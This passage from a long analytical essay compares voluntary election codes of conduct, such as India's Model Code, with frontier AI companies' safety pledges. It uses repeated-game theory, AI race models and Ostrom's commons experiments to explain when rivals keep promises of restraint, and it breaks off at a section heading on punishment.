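# When rivals keep voluntary pledges of restraint: party codes of conduct and the safety commitments of AI developers

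## What a pledge of restraint is, and why parties and AI developers make them

India's political parties campaign under a Model Code of Conduct that has no statutory backing. PTI's *Model Code of Conduct for elections originated in 1960* (2024) traces it to a state election in Kerala and describes it as a set of conventions agreed by everyone involved in an election. The version in force in 1996, reprinted in Goodwin-Gill's *Codes of Conduct for Elections* (1998), forbids parties to appeal to caste or communal feeling for votes. It also bars ministers from announcing grants, laying foundation stones or promising new roads and drinking water once the Election Commission has announced an election. Parties need a rule against these things because they all win votes.

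In July 2023, several AI companies made a similar voluntary pledge. In the White House document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they committed to having their own staff and outside experts test each major new model for dangerous abilities by attacking it. This testing takes time, so a rival that skips it can release sooner.

Both are restraint pledges, which are public promises by competitors not to use a means of competing that would help any of them who used it alone. The companies' promise is worded as a duty to test major releases, but it fits the definition because it is also a promise not to rush them out untested. Some promises in such documents don't fit. For example, the same companies promised to build AI that helps with cancer detection and climate change, and no company falls behind its rivals by doing that.

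A code of conduct is a written set of pledges of restraint that parties agree among themselves or an election body sets for them. A signatory is a party or company that has formally accepted a pledge. Defection means doing what the pledge rules out, openly or in secret, while still bound by it.

Unlike a pledge, a law binds people who never agreed to it, and the state can punish those who break it. A contract requires consent, as a pledge does, but the injured side can go to court if it is broken. Kayitare, Medina Masías and colleagues (2017), in *Dialogues on Voluntary Codes of Conduct for Political Parties in Elections*, write that a voluntary code acts as a "contract" between the signatories but binds them only ethically, so a party whose rival breaks the code has grounds to complain but cannot sue.

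A unilateral promise is one that a competitor makes regardless of what its rivals do. The main example in AI is the safety framework, a policy that a lab publishes on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Competitors who make a joint pledge have an additional reason to hold back, because they expect their rivals to hold back too.

### Where party codes came from

According to The Hindu's *What is the model code of conduct?*, India's Election Commission circulated the code to all recognised parties in 1962, found that they followed it "by and large", and issued a comprehensive version in October 1979. Elsewhere, most codes date from around 1989 or later, when countries leaving civil war or one-party rule held competitive elections among parties that had little reason to trust one another. Namibia's parties agreed on one in September 1989, before the elections that led to independence.

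International bodies then took up the idea. In March 1994 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of parliaments, urged states to encourage parties, candidates and the media to adopt codes. It also commissioned the study by Goodwin-Gill, a legal scholar at Oxford, who collected codes from more than a dozen places and drew up a model code. Goodwin-Gill wrote that a code's binding quality "springs from the parties themselves", though some codes are binding because an electoral commission issued them under statute.

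The other standard text is *Code of Conduct for Political Parties Campaigning in Democratic Elections* (1999), by International IDEA, an intergovernmental institute in Stockholm. The institute's staff compared 18 codes from 15 countries and spent a year consulting election officials. The text defines a code as a set of rules of behaviour for parties and their supporters in an election, "to which the parties ideally will voluntarily agree", and which may later become law. The definition includes "ideally" because codes arise in several ways. The United Nations wrote Cambodia's into the 1992 electoral law, while Namibia's parties negotiated theirs. In Sierra Leone in 1996, the parties agreed on a text and seem to have expected parliament to enact it, but it never did. An election commission may also issue a code itself.

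One reason to prefer a pledge to a law is that some kinds of restraint are very hard to legislate. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, gives the example of codes that oblige parties to act with "self-restraint", a term that would be hard to enforce in court. A constitution may also forbid a legislature from imposing limits that parties can still accept by agreement. In the 1990s, a Florida official proposed a board to review campaign conduct. Because the constitutional protection of speech ruled out penalties, candidates would have signed voluntarily, and press reports of breaches would have been the only sanction. Kayitare and colleagues add that governments in fragile states may lack the capacity or the will to enforce the laws they already have.

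International IDEA also argues that parties are more likely to keep commitments they have freely made. This is plausible, but the institute does not present it as a finding. ACE Project's contributors, however, suggest that when foreign governments or agencies press for a code, parties may sign because they expect to be free to ignore it.

### Frontier labs and the pressure of rivals

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer medical questions and plan a task without separate training for each. Customers can move to whichever lab has the best model, and investors watch who is ahead. Suppose one lab delays a model for two months of extra testing while a rival releases an equivalent. The cautious lab loses business, and the public faces much the same risk as it would have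 without the delay, because the rival's model is already in use. Each lab might well prefer that all of them test for two months, but it gains little by being the only one to do so.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) collects reactions to the newest pledge, and complaints about this competitive pressure run through them. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, blamed "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions and called for liability and regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting development. President Trump described the race as one between the United States and China, with no "second place".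 These statements come from interested people and do not measure the pressure, but they do locate it both between companies and between the two countries. A pledge among American companies can relieve only the pressure those companies put on one another.

Rival developers have made three joint pledges that matter here:

- In July 2023 the White House published eight voluntary commitments by leading developers, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September.
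- On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.
- On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

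The first and third also fit the last part of International IDEA's definition. The 2023 companies intended their commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the 2026 signatories acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps" later.

### The parts of a pledge

Kayitare and colleagues describe a code's scope by who signs and is bound by it, where and for how long it applies, and what its goals are. Comparing an election code with an AI pledge requires a slightly different list: who drafted it, who signed it, how specific the promise is, who monitors it, what sanction follows a breach, when it ends, and who didn't join.

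Most practitioners think that parties keep codes they have written themselves. Goodwin-Gill cites Patrick Merloe of the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports elections abroad, who warned that codes copied mechanically from other countries would probably improve campaign behaviour less. The Caribbean state of St Kitts and Nevis is a partial counterexample. An inconclusive election there in 1993 led to violent clashes and a short state of emergency. Before the next election, in 1995, church organisations and the chamber of commerce prepared a code to which the parties contributed, and Commonwealth observers thought it had a good effect. This was only one election in a very small country, but it suggests that a code can work without the parties drafting it themselves.

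A pledge usually binds more people than those who sign it. Under the 1999 model code, a party is responsible for its leader, officials, candidates and members, and must take reasonable steps to restrain its supporters. A party leader can therefore sign in good faith and supporters can still break the pledge. A chief executive has much more control over employees than a party leader has over supporters, so a lab's pledge should be easier to carry out once the company wants to.

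Some pledges are much more specific than others. Malawi's 1994 code included the rule "Parties must use acceptable language", which is so vague that a breach would be very hard to prove. In Namibia and Cambodia, the parties had to meet every fortnight, and anyone could see whether a party attended. The 2026 accord became somewhat more specific on 3 December, when company leaders and the chairs of the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines, including the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds January dates for control standards and board reviews.

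Goodwin-Gill insists that "no law and no code is self-applying", so a pledge needs a monitor, someone who checks whether the signatories keep it. The detection lag is the time between a defection and when the other signatories learn of it. In St Kitts and Nevis, a compliance committee met every day to consider reports of violations, and it recommended a ban on motorcades after several violent incidents. India's Election Commission sent camera crews to rallies in 1996. Competitors can also monitor each other, for example through the councils of signatories that the ACE Project mentions, which meet to settle disputes.

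Most campaigning happens in public, so rivals often learn of a broken pledge within hours, though vote-buying can stay hidden. But AI labs train and test their models in-house, so rivals may learn of a broken pledge months later or never. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab.

A sanction is any penalty for defection, from public criticism to a fine or retaliation. International IDEA treats public exposure as the basic sanction, and says disqualification or criminal penalties could follow if the code becomes law. Stronger sanctions have usually needed an authority with its own power. In Bosnia in 1996, an election appeals body found that the ruling party in the Serb entity had tied humanitarian aid to voter registration in one municipality. The body took away 25 per cent of the party's campaign funding and ordered an apology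 to the victims. Where no such body exists, Goodwin-Gill expects a serious breach to end with the losers refusing to accept the result and foreign observers refusing to certify the election.

Election codes end on a fairly predictable date. The 1999 model runs at least from the start of campaigning until officials certify the results. The 2023 AI commitments have no predictable end date, because they last until regulation replaces them. An escape clause, unlike an end date, lets a signatory stop complying under stated conditions, such as a rival's conduct, while the pledge stays in force for everyone else.

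Finally, an outsider is a competitor that has not signed and gains if the signatories hold back. In Sierra Leone, one party, which the others saw as the government's creation, at first stayed out of the association through which the parties cooperated, but later joined. The AI pledges differ in which competitors are outside them. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which gained further signatories by February 2025. The 2026 accord has no Chinese signatories.

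### Three meanings of "holding"

People who say that a pledge held may mean that the signatories did what the text required, that they behaved differently from how they would have without the pledge, or that they kept it even after doing so had come to be against their interests. A pledge can pass one of these tests and fail another.

St Kitts and Nevis shows how a code can affect behaviour even when candidates break part of it. The code called for a campaign about "issues rather than personalities". The Commonwealth observers found the reverse, with personal invective common, so the candidates plainly broke that clause. Yet there was little violence, and the observers gave much of the credit to the daily committee. If they were right, the code helped limit violence, which mattered more than stopping the insults.

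The second test is hard to pass in Sierra Leone because the parties were already cooperating through their association when they agreed on a code. Goodwin-Gill credits that cooperation with keeping violence and intimidation out of the campaign, although rebel attacks continued. The code may have added something, but it is just as possible that the parties wrote down what they were already doing. The same doubt applies to the 2026 accord, since Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already take some of its steps in some form or had promised them before.

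The third test depends on circumstances that may never arise. Signatories to the 1999 model code promise to accept a certified result, but this constrains only a party that loses. Similarly, a lab's promise to withhold a dangerous model is easy to keep until the lab has such a model and a competitor is about to release one. A pledge that has never been hard to keep has not yet been put to this test.

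### The evidence and its weaknesses

Game theory can show when each rival benefits from keeping a promise, but its answers depend on assumptions about what the rivals want and can see. Experiments with volunteers can isolate the effect of a promise or a punishment, though the stakes are far lower than in an election or a product launch. Case histories involve real stakes but rarely show what would have happened without the pledge.

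Statistical studies try to supply that comparison across many elections or companies, but they are prone to selection bias. International IDEA observes that every code it reviewed came from a time when democracy faced significant challenges, so a simple count could make codes look like a cause of violence. Audits of AI companies score what the companies have published, so they don't detect pledges broken in secret. Legal and technical analysis can describe how outsiders might check and enforce a pledge among labs, but much of what it describes has not yet been tested on a lab that wanted to cheat.

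## Theory: when keeping a promise pays each rival

Suppose two parties promise each other not to spread false stories during a campaign. Each would gain votes by breaking the promise while the other kept it, yet both would rather have a clean campaign than a dirty one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and describe it with four payoffs. A party gets T if it defects while its rival holds back, and S if it holds back while its rival defects. Each gets R if both hold back, and P if neither does. The dilemma arises when T > R > P > S. The examples below use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in arbitrary units of whatever the rivals want, such as votes or profits.

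If the parties meet only once, each does better by defecting, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. A promise made beforehand doesn't change these payoffs, so in theory it makes no difference unless breaking it carries a penalty of its own.

### Why repetition can make a promise hold

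Parties usually do meet again, at next week's rallies and at the next election. Suppose both follow a rule known as a grim trigger: hold back until the other side defects, then defect in every round after that. Let δ be the weight a party places on the next round compared with this one, so that a payoff two rounds away counts for δ², and so on. Holding back for ever is then worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

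δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A party gains T − R by defecting for one round, and its payoff falls by T − P once its rival retaliates. With the example's numbers, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A party that values the next election at 90 per cent of this one, but sees only an even chance of surviving until then, has a δ of 0.45 and will defect. For AI developers, a round might be one generation of models. A lab that skips testing gains some months of sales but loses its rivals' restraint on the next generation. That loss matters little to a lab about to run out of money.

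An outside sanction lowers T. If a defector expects to lose one unit to a fine or to angry voters, T falls to 4 and the threshold falls to one third. If it expects to lose two units, it gains nothing by defecting. The election appeals body in Bosnia applied this kind of pressure when it cut a party's campaign funding.

Meeting the condition makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each rival expects the others to defect, none gains by holding back alone, so permanent mutual defection is also stable. A written pledge can still help, even without penalties, because each rival can learn from it what the others expect and which acts they will treat as defection.

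### Late discovery and lasting wins

The calculation so far assumes that the rival finds out before the next round. If there is a detection lag of k rounds, the defector collects T in all of them, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A lag of one round gives the same threshold as before, 0.5, and a lag of four rounds raises it to about 0.84. The formula also gives the longest lag in discovering defections at which rivals can still sustain a pledge, which is six rounds when δ is 0.9.

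For most campaign offences k is small. For a lab's promise to test its models it could be several generations.

Retaliation also assumes that the defector can still be hurt. A party that wins by cheating may use its time in office to appoint the election commission and take over state broadcasting. A lab that gets ahead in secret may use its better model to speed up its own research until nobody can catch it. Let w be the chance that a defector wins for good before the others can respond, and suppose that a permanent winner goes on collecting T. The condition is then

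δ^k(1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The lowest δ that sustains the pledge, with the same payoffs, is:

| Chance of a lasting win (w) | Lag of 1 round | Lag of 2 rounds | Lag of 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 or more | none below 1 | none below 1 | none below 1 |

The last row matters most for AI. Once a defector has an even chance of winning for good, no amount of patience is enough to sustain the promise, and faster detection helps only if it also lowers w. The cut-off of 0.5 depends on the example's payoffs, and would be lower if permanent victory were worth more than T a round, as a monopoly might be.

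### Last rounds, false alarms, outsiders and numbers

If both sides know which round is the last, both defect in it because neither can be punished afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In an election, a party might publish a smear on the eve of the vote, when the victim has no time to reply. But parties that will meet at later elections still have something to lose, and an election body can impose penalties after the count. An AI lab faces a last round if it believes its next model will decide the race, even if its rivals expect many more rounds.

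The argument fails if players don't know which round is the last, because there is always some chance of another round. Experimenters use this by ending games at random. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), play lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of stopping after each round.

Mistaken accusations are a separate danger. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can't see how much the others produce. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or only that demand was weak. If the members never respond to low prices, cheating is profitable, so they have to start price wars from time to time even when everyone has kept the agreement.

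The same logic applies to the simple game. Suppose that in each round there is a chance f that an honest rival looks like a defector and sets off permanent retaliation. The condition becomes δ(1 − f) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A 10 per cent chance of a false alarm raises the threshold for δ only from 0.5 to about 0.56, but the pledge then collapses after ten rounds on average, even if nobody breaks it. In an election, a party can't easily tell whether its rival's leaders ordered an attack on its supporters or local activists acted alone. Similarly, a sudden jump in a lab's capabilities may come from skipped safety work or from a better algorithm.

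Shorter punishments limit the damage from mistakes, as long as they still deter. With the example's payoffs, one round of retaliation is never enough, because the defector gains two units now and loses two later, when they count for less. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62.

Outsiders weaken a pledge by making restraint less rewarding. If a competitor that hasn't signed takes one unit from each signatory that holds back, R falls from 3 to 2 and the threshold rises to 0.75. If it takes two units, R equals P, and the signatories do no better by all holding back than by all fighting. A new party that keeps using smears can do this to established parties that have given up smears. Chinese developers could do the same to the American labs that signed the 2026 accord.

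Adding signatories brings outsiders in, but it also makes the pledge harder to keep. Suppose n companies share a market equally while all of them hold back, one defector can take the whole market for a round, and nobody earns anything after that. The threshold is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two companies and 0.8 for five, the number of AI developers that signed the 2026 accord alongside the chipmaker Nvidia. The threshold rises because a defector has more rivals to take from and each signatory has less to lose. Retaliation is also harder in a group. If a party answers one rival's smears by smearing everybody, it punishes parties that kept their word, and if it waits for someone else to respond, perhaps nobody will.

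*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that violations are easier to observe when there are few labs, but that each pair that makes its own deal still has to draft it and arrange for its verification. Covering every pair takes one deal for two labs and ten for five.

### Races in which nobody can retaliate

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a one-round AI race. Each team draws a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

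If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the risk of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity, meaning that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five. But if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, more teams can mean less risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more rivals.

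In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information can increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows both teams' skills, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay ahead. The case for short detection lags rests on a different kind of information. Monitoring a pledge shows whether rivals have kept it, which is useful only if someone can still respond. The teams in the model instead learn how strong their rivals are, and the race has no later round in which to punish anyone.

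In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same industry-wide total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises existential risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models labs that each choose once what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and the lab counts only its own part of the danger this adds for the whole industry. In the main scenario, three labs spend half their computing power this way. They go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff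 would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison matters more than the absolute figures.

If only one lab slows to the common pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring. A safety pledge that doesn't limit speed also loses part of its effect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs race harder, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

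Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But the labs in Gan's model choose their pace once and can't respond to one another later, so the result is the same as in the one-round dilemma. Testing whether the threat of retaliation could sustain such a pledge requires a model with more than one round.

### Models with commitments and responses

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation between developers more likely, which correspond closely to the payoffs above. Shared upside means a higher R, shared downside a lower P, and low advantage a lower T. Low exposure means a higher S, so a lab loses less if it holds back and its rival doesn't. High trust means each developer is confident that the others will cooperate.

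The condition for restraint to last doesn't include S, because it assumes that both sides have begun by holding back. S matters when a lab is unsure what its rival will do. If a lab believes with probability q that its rival will follow the grim trigger, and otherwise expects it to defect every time, then with the example's payoffs and a δ of 0.6, holding back in the first round is worthwhile only if q is at least one half. With a δ of 0.8, q needs to be only one seventh. Trust and patience can therefore partly replace each other, and a pledge between suspicious rivals is more likely to begin if being cheated once does little harm.

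The most direct model of a safety pledge comes from Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers race towards a large prize over many rounds. Working safely costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while working unsafely costs nothing extra and proceeds at a higher speed s. An unsafe developer risks losing everything in a disaster. With s = 1.5, the race falls into three zones:

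- If the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent, unsafe work is better for the developers individually and together.
- Between about 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better together by working safely, but each is drawn to unsafe work.
- Above 78 per cent, safe work wins without any agreement.

Only the middle zone needs a pledge. In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers can promise each other to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both agree. The other developer or an outside institution can then slow down a developer who breaks it. Developers who never promised are not punished. In simulations of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well, the option to promise produced more safe work in the middle zone than punishment alone, and it didn't suppress risk-taking where that was better for everyone.

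Peer punishment had to be efficient, though. It worked best when it slowed the punisher much less than the offender. When it slowed both equally, some developers promised and then cheated. In the model, punishment also begins in the round after the offence, without a long delay for detection, and it directly slows the cheat, which no rival can do to a frontier lab today. The most successful strategy in the middle zone was to work safely only if the other side had also promised, which resembles a pledge with an escape clause for a rival's conduct.

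*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to the repeated game with a detection lag. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

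The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single effective hazard rate. Pacing can't last if this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β). If the rate is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer a stable strategy. Between the two thresholds, both pacing and racing are stable, and a firm that slows down alone may lose by doing so. In one of their examples from this range, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it races too.

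In a version where the hazard is never high enough to make one firm slow down while its rival races, the grim trigger sustains permanent pacing if and only if each firm earns at least as much when both pace as when both race. This condition looks easier to meet than the one in the simple game because there is no detection lag, so a firm that cheats gains no lead before its rival responds.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model, after a delay L. A firm that cheats can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races at full speed. When the hazard is moderate, pacing is sustainable only up to some maximum delay. They suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. When the hazard is high, pacing is sustainable whatever the delay, because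 racing would endanger the firm itself.

Faster detection can also make restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Improving detection can then make things worse at first, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Very fast detection makes immediate stopping stable again.

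The chance of a lasting win may also change while a pledge is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two countries, one six months behind the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but under 6 months two years later. After about 19 months, monitoring good enough to deter cheating is no longer worth its cost. Halving that cost extends the limit to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. The model is of states, but the frontier labs are also close to one another, so a pause among them might leave even less time to respond.

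### Do the rivals agree on the game?

All of these models assume known payoffs, but real rivals dispute them, and some of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. In January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that. If they meant it, R is greater than T for them, and they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would hold back if sure that the others would, but they lack that assurance. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also rejects the standard description, and it lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom.

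*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that countries' choices depend on their beliefs in a similar way. The leading country prefers a joint moratorium to racing alone if it expects a disaster to be bad enough. The disaster need not be as bad if racing is more likely to cause one, but it must be worse if the leader is more likely to lose its lead. A developer that thinks AI is fairly safe might prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so that P exceeds R. A governing party that controls the television stations might likewise prefer a campaign without restraint on either side to a fair one. Neither would then have a reason to keep a pledge that restrains it, however patient it is.

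Rivals can also disagree about what counts as defection. Under India's ban on announcing grants before an election, a minister who repeats last year's promise could deny having announced anything. A lab bound by the 2023 commitments could avoid testing a new model by calling it a minor update. If each side believes the other cheated first, the result is the same as a false alarm.

The theory can still be useful without exact payoffs. As long as T exceeds R and R exceeds P, restraint is harder to sustain with longer lags, a higher chance of a lasting win, or more frequent false alarms. The condition has to hold for every signatory by its own estimate of the payoffs, so whether the pledge lasts depends on the one most tempted to defect. Specific wording and a monitor whose rulings both sides accept can settle many disputes over what counts as a breach.

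This doesn't help with a signatory that never preferred mutual restraint. Outsiders can't observe a signatory's payoffs, so anyone can explain a broken pledge afterwards by supposing that T was high. A fair test therefore has to use facts that were observable before anyone knew whether the pledge held.

### What the theory predicts

Experiments can vary some of these conditions directly, and records of cartels and election pacts allow rougher comparisons. If the theory is right, they should show the following:

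- Rivals keep promises about visible conduct more often than promises about hidden conduct, even within the same document. Shortening the detection lag should reduce defection, provided that someone can still respond.
- Defection becomes more common as a known end approaches, and less common if the rivals expect to meet again or face penalties afterwards.
- Pledges fail more often when one victory could bring lasting control, whether of a state or of a technology. Better monitoring won't rescue them unless it leaves time to stop the winner.
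- Some pledges collapse although nobody has broken them. This should happen less often where a trusted monitor investigates before anyone retaliates.
- Signatories defect more often as an outsider gains ground at their expense.
- Larger groups break their pledges more often than pairs do, unless an outside body imposes the sanctions.
- A promise with no later rounds and no sanction changes nothing. If people keep such promises anyway, they care about something that these payoffs leave out, such as their own honesty.

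The models also leave open whether public reports on unreleased AI systems would help labs keep a promise to go slowly. Such reports show rivals whether a lab is keeping its promise, but also how close it is to overtaking them. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that knowing how close a rival is makes labs less careful, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model of delayed deployment, early disclosure helps to sustain restraint. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the labs have a working pledge when the reports begin.

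## Experiments: promises, punishment and observers

Game theory predicts that rivals who know when their dealings will end won't keep a promise unless breaking it carries a penalty. In laboratory experiments, most volunteers keep their promises even without a penalty. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared promises alone, punishment alone, and the two combined.

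In these experiments, eight people shared a resource that they could overuse, as fishing crews can overfish a lake. In each round, every participant received tokens and divided them between the shared resource and a safe alternative that paid 5 cents a token. According to *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999), a group that put X tokens into the resource earned 18X − 0.25X² cents more than the safe alternative would have paid, and the members shared this gain in proportion to the tokens each put in.

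The gain peaks at 324 cents, when X is 36. But a participant who adds a token keeps the return on it, while all eight bear the resulting fall in the return on the other tokens. If all eight consider only their own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the gain drops to 128 cents, or 39 per cent of the maximum.

The experimenters varied the temptation by giving each person either 10 or 25 tokens a round. If seven members keep to an equal share of the best total, the eighth gains about 41 cents by doing the same and about 76 cents by putting in 10 tokens. Putting in 20, which is possible only in the 25-token version, gains the eighth member just over a dollar. They halved earnings in that version to keep pay similar. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the larger allowance raises T.

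The results below are for the 25-token version and come from Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*. Net yield is the group's gain as a percentage of the most it could have gained.

| What participants could do | Net yield | Net yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
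| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

After each discussion the participants returned to their terminals and chose anonymously, and nobody enforced their agreements. Even so, a single discussion more than doubled the yield. They broke their agreements 25 per cent of the time after one discussion, and 13 per cent of the time when they could talk before every round.

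In the 10-token version, groups that talked before every round reached 99 per cent of the maximum, compared with 34 per cent for groups that couldn't talk. The groups that talked broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions, or 5 per cent. The theory's claim that unenforced promises are worthless is therefore wrong, but people do break them more often when cheating pays better, as the theory predicts.

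Ostrom's 1999 review gives lower figures for some of the 25-token groups: −3 per cent without talking, which is worse than ignoring the resource altogether, and 62 per cent with repeated talk. If anything, these figures show a larger effect of talking.

The setting made promises easier to keep in several ways. After every round the group learned how many tokens had gone into the resource, so the detection lag was a single round, although nobody learned who had cheated. All eight participants had the same allowance, there were no outsiders, and nobody could win the game permanently. Participants earned $15 to $25 for a session of an hour or more, so keeping a promise cost them little. Rival parties share at least the short detection lag, but AI developers share almost none of these conditions.

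### Why talking works

Talking lets people work out the best joint strategy, but participants in one experiment also needed an agreement to keep to it. Ostrom describes this test by Moir, who told participants in a similar game exactly how many tokens would earn the group the most. They changed their behaviour in the next round and then went back to overusing the resource.

Participants also needed a chance to complain. When total investment was higher than agreed, those who could talk again scolded the unknown cheat. Ostrom reports that a remark like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheat keep to the agreement again. This mild public criticism worked even though the cheats were anonymous and would lose no money by ignoring it.

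The pattern holds beyond one laboratory. Balliet (2010) combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. The average effect was d = 1.01, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results. If results follow a bell curve, this means the average person who can communicate cooperates more than about 84 per cent of those who can't.

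Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect on cooperation (1.21) than written messages (0.46). Communication also helped larger groups more. This can be consistent with the prediction that larger groups break their pledges more often, because Balliet measured how much communication improves cooperation, and a large group can improve more than a pair and still cooperate less. There was no statistically clear difference between communicating only before a repeated game and also communicating during it, so the advantage of repeated talk in Ostrom's figures may not be general.

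A published pledge is a written message, but rivals usually negotiate it in person, and some keep meeting afterwards. Namibia's parties had to attend fortnightly meetings, which are closer to the successful laboratory conditions than a signature alone is.

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to separate the reasons why face-to-face talk helps. Talking may make people feel closer, help them judge whether their partner is cooperative, and commit those who dislike breaking a promise. It raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. About 74 per cent of that increase, or some 41 points, came from people judging their partner and acting on that judgement. The remaining 15 points or so came from everything else, including any effect of the promise itself.

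Judging the other person is less useful when the promise is between organisations. A party leader may judge a rival correctly, but the rival's activists may still break the promise. A chief executive may leave, or face pressure from investors that didn't exist when the rivals met. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate what a meeting between the leaders of parties or companies can achieve.

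### What punishment adds

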